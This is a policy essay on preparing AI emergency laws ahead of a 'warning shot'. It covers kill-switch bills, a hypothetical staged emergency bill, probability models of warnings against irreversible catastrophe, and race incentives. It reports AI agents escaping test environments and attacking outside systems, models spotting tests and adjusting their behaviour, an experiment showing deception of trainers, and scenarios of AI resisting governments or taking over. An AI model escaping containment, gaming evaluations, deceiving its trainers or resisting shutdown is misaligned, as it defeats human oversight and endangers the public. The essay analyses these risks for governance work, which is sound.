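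*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, recommends drafting "off-the-shelf" agreements for use after an AI crisis. Governments would settle the main duties first, write the rest as separate modules to match to the event, and rely on existing bodies for enforcement. The paper cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol as an example. The United States had led the drafting of an amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, gases that replaced CFCs but warm the climate, years before enough governments were willing to adopt one.

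Kigali shows the value of having a draft, but it did not follow a sudden disaster, so it is not evidence that a crisis will create the missing support. Chatham House also suggests postponing hard questions, such as enforcement and who pays, until governments are ready to adopt an agreement. Negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement postponed their hardest question, and 18 months later the agreement was still not in force because that question was unresolved.

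The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks AI is on course to cause human extinction, wants much larger preparations. In MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. Governments could build it before they agree on whether to use it. It would have several levels, from limited restrictions to a halt lasting decades.

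Barnett and Scher's questions show how much is still missing. They ask whether the president could halt AI development tomorrow, and under which laws, and whether officials would have a second way to shut down a data centre if the first failed. They particularly stress emergency plans, which should cover both limiting the damage and learning the right lesson. They worry that people will settle for "shallow, local patches", such as OpenAI's repairs to its test systems in early July.

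A cheaper proposal is for organisations to plan in advance how they would respond together to an AI failure. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and include little about a joint response. Under the proposal, a public authority would keep a set of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for them. Each plan would state what would make the organisation act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. Comparing the plans could reveal, for instance, that an AI company expected its cloud provider to cut off a runaway model while the provider had no plan to do so.

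Mengesha calls this a Scenario Response Registry. It could start with a few willing organisations and regular exercises. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with access to public computing power, and making organisations post a bond that they lose if they fail to act as promised. But some organisations might still file plans they could not or would not carry out. The registry also depends on someone noticing the event, which was OpenAI's main difficulty in July.

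### A short bill with triggers

Trigger-based legislation creates powers that officials can use only after a defined event. Legislators can debate the powers in a calm period and do not need to vote again in the emergency. Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies* describes a British proposal from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience for emergency powers to get information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models.

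A British amendment shows what such a law might look like. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed it with help from the campaign group ControlAI, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs, from both main parties and others, had sponsored it by early June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in. The amendment, published as UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, would allow regulations giving a minister power to shut down data centres or AI systems. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise important computer systems and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days.

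The amendment sets no end date for a shutdown order. It also covers only AI systems available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in Britain, so it would probably not cover a research model that a company used only internally.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require the secretary of homeland security to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before ordering a shutdown, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). FindLaw lists the bill's triggers, which include at least 10 deaths, more than $100 million in damage, and an AI system that hides its abilities or evades shutdown.

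A short American bill could combine parts of both. The version below is hypothetical:

1. Companies that train frontier AI must report within 72 hours if a model escapes its test environment or enters another organisation's systems without permission. This applies all the time, including to models used only internally.
2. The secretary of homeland security may declare an AI emergency after receiving written advice from the government's own AI testers, and must send Congress the reasons within seven days.
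3. The declaration starts only the powers that the evidence supports, as set out in the table.
4. An independent board begins an investigation at once and reports within six months. Any permanent rule needs a new law.

| Stage | Evidence the secretary needs | Power that starts | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has entered another organisation's systems without permission | Order AI companies to keep and search their records and answer questions | After 14 days |
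| Restriction | Technical evidence that the system is still active and could kill 10 people or do $100 million in damage | Order a named company to pause a model or a test | After 7 days, or up to 30 if a judge agrees |
| General pause | Evidence that other companies' models probably have the same dangerous fault | Pause the training or use of those models | After 30 days, unless Congress passes an extension |

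The stages exist because most alarms will probably be false. Suppose companies report 200 harmless incidents a year, a real emergency happens once in ten years, and officials wrongly act on 1% of the harmless reports. Over ten years they would declare 20 false emergencies and at most one real one, so about 95% of declarations would be mistakes. Ordering a search of records by mistake is a nuisance, but a mistaken general pause could shut down services that hospitals use. Companies would also want protection from lawsuits if they obeyed an order in good faith. Australian stakeholders asked for this protection, and for clear thresholds, when the government consulted them on last-resort powers over critical infrastructure, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *SOCI directions powers reforms consultation and feedback summary*.

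If this bill had been law when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, the secretary could have ordered every large AI company to search its records, even though nobody knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI might then have discovered its role up to four days sooner. An order to pause the tests, like the kill switch, would have added little. The reporting duty would have mattered more, because it would have covered what an OpenAI team saw in late May. Afterwards, the board could have examined the records that OpenAI kept out of the August investigation.

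The bill specifies who declares an emergency, but only for one country. The essay *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* raises the harder question of who would decide that an AI incident had become international.

### Drafts for the wrong event

The example bill would be useless against a terrorist who used AI to design a pathogen, because the AI system would be obeying its user and would not have broken into anything. Plans often fail because they were written for a different kind of event. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) points out that pandemic influenza topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020. Yet the preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. In the United States, 12 of the government's 15 national emergency planning scenarios were about terrorism.

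They recommend preparing capabilities that would be useful in many different events, instead of predicting which event will happen. To show how, they considered four threats: loss of control, AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks and extreme concentration of power. They varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, to get eight scenarios for each threat. For each scenario, they judged whether a capability would help, whether the government could use it in time, whether there was a substitute and what side effects it would have.

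Quick coordination between government agencies was useful in many scenarios but decisive in only 4%. Containing an AI system already in use was useful less often but decisive in 32%. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities had no substitute, so lacking just one of them could ruin the response. The researchers rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, so the numbers only illustrate the method.

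The method still suggests how to write a bill. Reporting duties and investigators would help after many kinds of event, so one bill can provide for both. More specialised remedies, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, could go into separate bills that legislators use only if they fit the event. Very broad emergency powers would also cover more events but would be easier to abuse.

### Hoping for a disaster

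Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, thinks it is callous to hope for a disaster that would make campaigning easier. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore also argues that this approach would not work, because an event changes people's minds only if they already know that what they are seeing is a sign of danger, recognise it quickly, and can tell from it what to do. Elmore's own turning point was ChatGPT. Years of thinking about language and computers had prepared Elmore to see the implications of a machine that could hold a conversation, and Elmore quit a job in another field to campaign.

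Elmore's counterexample is AI deception. She says that people in AI safety had agreed that a model deceiving its trainers would be a reason to stop. When an Anthropic experiment showed something like this, experts argued over whether it was what they had meant, and the chance to act on it passed. Elmore concludes that campaigners should spend their time persuading the public now, which they would have to do even without a disaster.

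Much of this supports preparation, since a draft bill gives alarmed people something to ask for. But money and attention spent on drafting can't be spent on persuasion, and the events of 2026 suggest that persuasion was scarcer. Congress already had many AI proposals, and more drafts would not have changed Trump's mind or settled the argument over state laws.

Advocates can ask politicians and company leaders now what evidence would convince them to act, and publish the answers. People are more likely to answer honestly before they know who the event will embarrass. Such commitments are still easy to reinterpret, as the argument over deception showed.

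### Companies can prepare too

Anyone with a proposal can use a policy window, including AI companies. They have more lawyers than campaign groups and know much more about their own systems. A company could have a weak federal bill ready that would override state laws, or offer a voluntary agreement before legislators can write a binding one. Wilkinson and colleagues expect that the governments, institutions and companies that have prepared will shape the rules after a crisis, so AI companies could have the most influence if they prepare best.

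However, companies could still prepare for a crisis even if their opponents refused to. If Coffee is right, a crisis is one of the few times when an industry's opponents have a chance, and they would waste it if they had no draft legislation ready. Reporting duties and independent investigators would also reduce the companies' information advantage.

Small groups can write bills. ControlAI drafted a bill to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence, and Sobel introduced it in Parliament. But it was a private member's bill, and Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI as ‘toolkit’ developed to support AI* noted that such bills very rarely become law. Publishing a draft early shows opponents what to attack, but this is probably worth accepting, because a secret draft gets no outside criticism and would look much more opportunistic when it appeared.

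### Preparing, waiting and welcoming

Preparation could also reduce the pressure to act today. A law that does nothing until a disaster costs companies little now, so legislators might pass it and tell voters that they have dealt with AI. Mengesha warns that organisations may treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation. Legislators could guard against this by putting some duties into force immediately, as the example bill does with incident reporting, which could reduce risk even if no disaster occurred.

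Preparing for an event differs from waiting for one, because waiting delays rules that could pass now. Welcoming an event goes further by treating the harm as useful, and at worst could lead someone to keep quiet about a danger they could have prevented. Wilkinson and colleagues say that crises are not desirable, but they also argue that rapid progress on global rules may be possible only after one, which a government could easily use as an excuse to wait. Mengesha rejects waiting for a disaster to create the missing institutions. Barnett and Scher suggest looking for safe ways to give a warning, such as controlled demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. These would harm nobody but would probably attract less attention than a real disaster.

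The plan also depends on all four premises being true. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the plan would have about a 24% chance of working. That chance could easily justify paying a few lawyers and engineers to prepare, but it is a poor reason to postpone a useful rule that could pass today.

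## When the first serious event cannot be undone

Preparing a law for use after a disaster is worthwhile only if people can still pass and enforce it afterward. An irreversible event is a catastrophe after which no rule can restore what was lost or return control to people. Human extinction is the clearest example, and a permanent takeover by AI systems would be another, even if most people survived. If such an event came before any recoverable disaster, the laws prepared in advance would be useless.

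### No second try

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People learned to manage epidemics, poisonous foods and car accidents by trial and error, limiting the damage when something went wrong and doing better the next time. Bostrom argued that nobody can do this with an existential risk, because there is no next time. Governments have to anticipate the danger and pay to prevent it before it has ever happened.

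Physicists were in this position before the first atomic bomb test in 1945. Some had worried that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They could not safely test this, so they relied on calculations, which indicated that it would not happen. Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because people can act only on what they know at the time. But that danger depended on a narrow question in physics, and nobody can make a similar calculation of how a future AI model will behave.

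Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University who co-edited *Policy Shock*, examined why societies neglect such dangers in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). The title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse something they share, such as a fishery. Societies can learn from experience to prevent that, because the catch shrinks year after year. They get no such experience with a catastrophe that happens only once. Wiener gives three main causes of neglect:

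- People judge a risk by the examples they can remember, and for these risks they have none.
- One identified victim moves people, but very large numbers of victims leave them numb.
- The prospect of punishment does little to deter whoever creates the risk. They may expect a bailout, or the disaster may destroy the institutions that would have punished them.

Slides from an earlier talk, Wiener's *Risk and Regulatory Policy* (2010), add that the public tends to worry more than experts do about unusual dangers that are easy to picture, but less than experts do about extreme dangers that have never happened. With the latter, no crisis occurs to raise public concern.

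Wiener concludes that the best argument for precaution against irreversible catastrophes is that people cannot learn from them, not that they are uncertain. Uncertainty is often a good reason to experiment. A regulator who is unsure about a new drug can approve it for a small group of patients and see what happens, but cannot run a similar trial of a catastrophe that ends civilisation.

*Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener, 2020) also discusses the limits of the argument for precaution. A precaution against one catastrophe can make another more likely. For example, a long halt to AI development might leave people with weaker tools against the next pandemic. Governments also cannot guard against every imaginable disaster, because the number grows as people consider less likely ones. Some precautions are cheap enough to take even against unlikely disasters. NASA quarantined its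 first Moon crews for three weeks in case they had brought back dangerous microbes, though nobody had found life on the Moon.

Wiener also accepts that regulators can learn from smaller catastrophes and near misses. So the argument against trial and error applies to the irreversible event, and does not show whether smaller events will come first.

### When small failures predict large ones

A severe AI failure may follow many smaller ones, as the accident at Three Mile Island followed the one at Davis-Besse. Bostrom accepted that small events are informative about some existential risks. For example, small meteors hit the Earth often enough to help scientists estimate how often a species-destroying one would hit. But he thought most of the serious existential risks had no such precedent.

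Estimates of large events can be far off even when there are plenty of small ones to study. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012) point out in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* that catastrophes tend to be "fat-tailed", meaning that a few may be enormously larger than the rest. Suppose that 1,000 AI incidents each do at least $1 million of damage. If incidents get ten times rarer with every tenfold increase in damage, about 100 of them will reach $10 million and about one will reach $1 billion. If they get 20 times rarer, about 50 will reach $10 million, but there is only about a one-in-eight chance that any will reach $1 billion. A twofold error in estimating how many incidents reach $10 million can therefore become an eightfold error at $1 billion.

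This kind of estimate also assumes that large failures have the same causes as small ones. That assumption is reasonable for meteors, and often for reactors, where a stuck valve can lead to either a brief shutdown or a meltdown, but it is less safe for AI. The online companion If Anyone Builds It argues that an AI able to kill everyone would not make the clumsy mistakes that let people shut it down. Almost any warning would therefore have to come from a much weaker system.

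Unlike a relief valve, an AI model can also behave differently when an inspector is present. In a November 2026 lecture, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that AI systems can recognise tests and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the tester wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Fewer failures could therefore mean that models have become safer or that they have become better at spotting tests.

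The events of 2026 still give some support to the more hopeful view. OpenAI's agents and the models tested by the UK AI Security Institute attacked outsiders, and people caught them before they did much harm. More capable models that were as willing to attack and as poorly monitored could do far more harm, so these incidents were useful warnings. They are less informative about a model that could defeat any attempt to stop it and knew that it could. Small failures are probably a better guide to disasters caused by careless testing than to those caused by a model that hides its intentions.

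### A race between warnings and catastrophe

A simple model helps to show how much depends on the order of events. It has four quantities:

- *w* is the average number of recoverable warnings per year.
- *x* is the yearly rate of irreversible events.
- *q* is the chance that a warning leads to effective rules.
- *L* is the time in years between that warning and the rules.

Warnings that lead to rules arrive at a rate of *q* × *w*, or *qw*. If warnings and irreversible events both happen at random, the chance that a successful warning comes first is *qw*/(*qw* + *x*). Nothing irreversible must then happen while people are writing and passing the rules, and the chance of that is e^(−*xL*). The chance that the rules arrive in time is therefore

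[*qw*/(*qw* + *x*)] × e^(−*xL*)

Suppose a warning comes every two years on average (*w* = 0.5), 40% of warnings lead to effective rules, and the rules take 1.4 years, about as long as the Oil Pollution Act took to pass after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Better preparation might raise that share to 60% and cut the lag to 0.3 years, or about 16 weeks.

| | Chance of rules in time if *x* = 0.05 | Chance of rules in time if *x* = 0.3 |
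|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.4, *L* = 1.4 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Only *q* improves, to 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Only *L* improves, to 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Both improve | 0.84 | 0.46 |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of the four quantities for AI. Still, preparation helps more when the danger is greater. A prepared society gains nine percentage points with *x* at 0.05 and about 20 with *x* at 0.3, though in the second case it is still more likely than not to fail. In that case there is also a 38% chance that the first serious event of either kind is irreversible, and preparing for the aftermath doesn't change that.

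The lag of 1.4 years is optimistic, because it counts only the time until the president signed the Act. Single-hull tankers did not have to start retiring until 1995, about six years after the spill. With a lag of six years, the values in the first row of the table would fall to 0.59 and 0.07. A rule that companies can phase in over a decade is therefore a poor model for rules against an irreversible event.

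The danger may also grow as AI becomes more capable. Suppose *x* starts at 0.05 and doubles every year. The formula no longer applies, but a numerical calculation using the same reasoning puts the chance of getting rules in time at about 0.30 with the slow response and 0.55 with the fast one. Early warnings become much more valuable than late ones. A successful 1.4-year effort to make rules would finish in time about 89% of the time if an event started it today, but only about 39% of the time if it started in three years, even assuming nothing irreversible had happened by then.

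More capable AI might cause more recoverable accidents too, but the extra warnings would not fully offset the added danger. If *w* and *x* both rose sixfold, to 3 and 0.3, a successful warning would be as likely as before to come first. Legislators would still need 1.4 years to act, though, so the chance of rules in time would fall from 0.75 to 0.53.

The model gives every warning the same chance of leading to rules, although repeated incidents may numb people or gradually build support. It treats rules as completely effective once adopted, and leaves out rules that governments make without a warning event. It also assumes that a warning does not itself make an irreversible event more likely, though some researchers dispute this.

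### What a warning needs to achieve

The 2026 checklist for warning shots has eight conditions in all:

1. Likely: the event is plausible, given what people now know about AI.
2. Timely: it happens early enough for people to prevent something worse.
3. Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
4. Sudden: it happens over a short time, so that people do not get used to it.
5. Unexpected: it surprises people enough to make them reconsider their beliefs.
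6. Attributed to AI: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
7. Backlash: people turn against further AI development instead of asking for more AI.
8. Response available: someone has a workable policy ready.

Likelihood and timing roughly correspond to *w* and *x* in the model, and the other six conditions affect *q*. If a warning had an 80% chance of meeting each of the six, given that it had met the previous ones, *q* would be only 0.26. With the slow response, the chance of rules in time would then be 0.67 or 0.20, depending on *x*.

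Two of the most commonly discussed warning shots are a pandemic that someone starts with the help of AI and an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure such as power or water supplies. Each would meet some of the conditions easily and others only with difficulty.

| Condition | AI-enabled pandemic | AI-enabled infrastructure attack |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible | Very plausible |
| Timely | Doubtful | Probably |
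| Visceral | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | Partly, since outbreaks grow over weeks | Yes, unless attacks worsen gradually |
| Unexpected | Probably | Only if it is unusually severe |
| Attributed to AI | Difficult | Often possible |
| Backlash | Weak | Weak at first |
| Response available | Partly, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA | Partly, such as security standards |

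A pandemic would be a poor trigger for AI rules mainly because it would be hard to attribute to AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and they never settled where the 1918 influenza began. Even if investigators could show that someone had made the pathogen, they would also have to show that AI had helped, and the pathogen might carry no trace of that.

The AI company's records might contain the evidence, but the company may keep old conversations only if its safeguards flagged them as dangerous. Safeguards that failed to stop the attacker may also have failed to flag the conversation. A careful attacker could split the work between several accounts and models, or run a freely available model on a private computer. A company that found the evidence might prefer to hide it.

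A severe pandemic could also delay regulation by occupying governments for years while AI companies carried on much as before. Governments would want AI's help in designing vaccines and tracking the disease, which would weaken any backlash against AI. After COVID-19, governments did little to prevent another pandemic, even without these complications.

An infrastructure attack would be easier to trace to AI. In 2025 and 2026 attackers used AI coding agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies, and the speed of the code changes was one sign that AI was involved. But when a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, early accounts did not confirm whether the attackers had used AI. People have also come to expect cyberattacks, and if such attacks become steadily more frequent, there may be no single moment that shocks people into acting.

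The backlash could also fail to produce limits on AI. If a hostile state carried out the attack during a war, people would probably blame the state. After its model Claude did much of the work in a 2025 hacking campaign, Anthropic argued that defenders need the same abilities that attackers use. That argument is reasonable, but it leads to more AI rather than limits on it. It might stop persuading people if attacks continued long enough for them to see that the defences were failing.

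The checklist is probably too strict as a general guide. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole, and without an identified victim. A worldwide halt to AI development, the goal behind the checklist, requires a backlash against that development, but a law on incident reporting could pass without such a backlash. The checklist is more persuasive as a warning that an enormous disaster involving AI could lead to better vaccines or firewalls but no new limits on frontier AI development.

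### How a warning could speed up development

The payoffs in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, show why a warning alone might not slow a race between AI developers. Two developers compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The payoffs are:

- for the developer that deploys first, (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
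- for the other, *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Here *V* is the value of a working AGI, *π* is the chance that it is safe, and *S* is the loser's share of the value. *D* is what each side loses in a disaster, and *I* is the cost of deploying. The loss from a disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines. A developer therefore prefers to go first whenever *V* is greater than

*I* / [(1 − 2*S*)*π*]

and *D* does not appear in that threshold at all.

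Suppose deployment costs 1 unit, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, the loser of the race gets nothing and a disaster would cost each side 100. A developer will race if the prize is worth more than 1.25, but deployment is a good bet in itself only if the prize is worth more than 26.25. The paper calls the range between these figures the "suicide region", where developers deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If a warning shot convinces both developers that a disaster would cost 200, the upper figure rises to 51.25 while the lower stays at 1.25, so the warning enlarges the region without slowing anyone down.

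The pressure is even stronger on a developer that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. With *D* at 100, a developer that put its own chance of success at 90% and its rival's at 80% would deploy even a worthless AGI to stop the rival from going first. The paper calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium".

These results depend on some strong assumptions:

- There are two developers, and each cares only about its average gain. The paper argues that adding more developers would not change the main result.
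- A disaster costs both sides the same amount.
- The loser gets almost nothing from a safe AGI.
- If one developer waits, the other will deploy.
- A warning changes what developers believe about *D* but not about *π*.

The result depends heavily on the fourth assumption. The paper contrasts its model with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers can still choose whether to race. In that study, restraint on both sides becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first, so a warning that raised people's estimate of that harm could help. A warning may therefore be much more useful before a race has properly begun, or if each side can check that the other has stopped.

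The assumption about *π* is also doubtful. Developers probably learned more from the Hugging Face break-in about how likely their systems were to misbehave than about how bad an AI catastrophe would be. If a warning cut the estimated chance of a safe AGI from 80% to 40%, the race threshold in the example would double from 1.25 to 2.5. The warning would then discourage racing somewhat, though only a little compared with the size of the danger.

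The paper is purely theoretical and does not test its predictions on real companies. Its theory does fit one event in 2026, when the heads of several AI companies asked for more government oversight while their companies kept developing new models. In the theory, a developer cannot safely stop alone but could gain from a rule that also bound its rivals.

The paper also proposes that each developer deposit money in advance and lose it for deploying an AGI without independent safety certification, whether or not any harm followed. Fully correcting the incentives would take a deposit of 2*D*, which nobody could pay if *D* is the cost of global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still raise the race threshold. Ordinary liability for harm, which made tanker owners more careful, would come too late because after such a disaster there might be nobody left to sue or to pay damages.

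### How much time is left

Christiano helped invent a standard method of training AI models on people's ratings and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that at the opening of his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would be in charge, and that a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. If development continued as fast as possible, he thought the chance was "something like a coin flip".

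In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published a few days later (Patel, 2026), Christiano said the risk of an AI takeover in the following year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he was speaking as a private citizen, and his view had changed partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

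These estimates are one expert's judgement, but they can be used in the arrival-rate model. If the risk were constant, a 10% chance in one year would make *x* about 0.11, and a 50% chance over three years would make it about 0.23. On the first estimate, the chance of rules in time would be 0.57 with the slow response and 0.72 with the fast one. On the second, it would be 0.34 with the slow response and 0.53 with the fast one.

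Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer after whom the lectures are named, told the same audience that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Hinton gave no date there, so his remarks support Christiano's general concern more than Christiano's numbers.

Others think the danger is remote. An essay in the magazine Noema calls extinction from a rogue AI extremely unlikely, because a superintelligent system would run into many physical limits first. It argues that researchers would have several "natural checkpoints" at which to deal with more concrete problems. In the model, that means many warnings for each irreversible event. The AI sceptics in the forecasting study of warning shots put the total risk by 2100 at about 0.1%. Spread evenly over the years, that would make *x* roughly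 0.00001, and rules would arrive in time in more than 99.9% of cases, even with the slow response.

The physical limits are a better argument against the risk of extinction than against the risk of a takeover, which would not require killing everyone. Checkpoints help only if somebody notices the problem and stops. Two OpenAI teams saw signs of the agents' activity in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but the company still restarted the tests. People disagree too widely about *x* for any calculation to settle how urgent the problem is. Anyone who accepts Christiano's figures has good reason to want binding limits before any warning, though waiting for more evidence is reasonable on the sceptics' figures.

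Christiano also gave reasons why a warning might be hard to act on. According to Gibbs, he expects that an AI system resisting a government could recruit human allies and create confusion about what was happening. People might not be able to tell whether the AI was at fault or whether the government or a technology company was abusing it. The dispute over how to explain a disaster, which normally follows it, would then take place during it, and the AI system would take part.

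A slowdown after a warning could also fail if an adversary stole the companies' models or methods and continued without them. Constantin reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, though he admits that few people share this view. He thinks the fixes would take at least several months and possibly a year. If companies waited for a warning before starting them, this would add to the time legislators needed.
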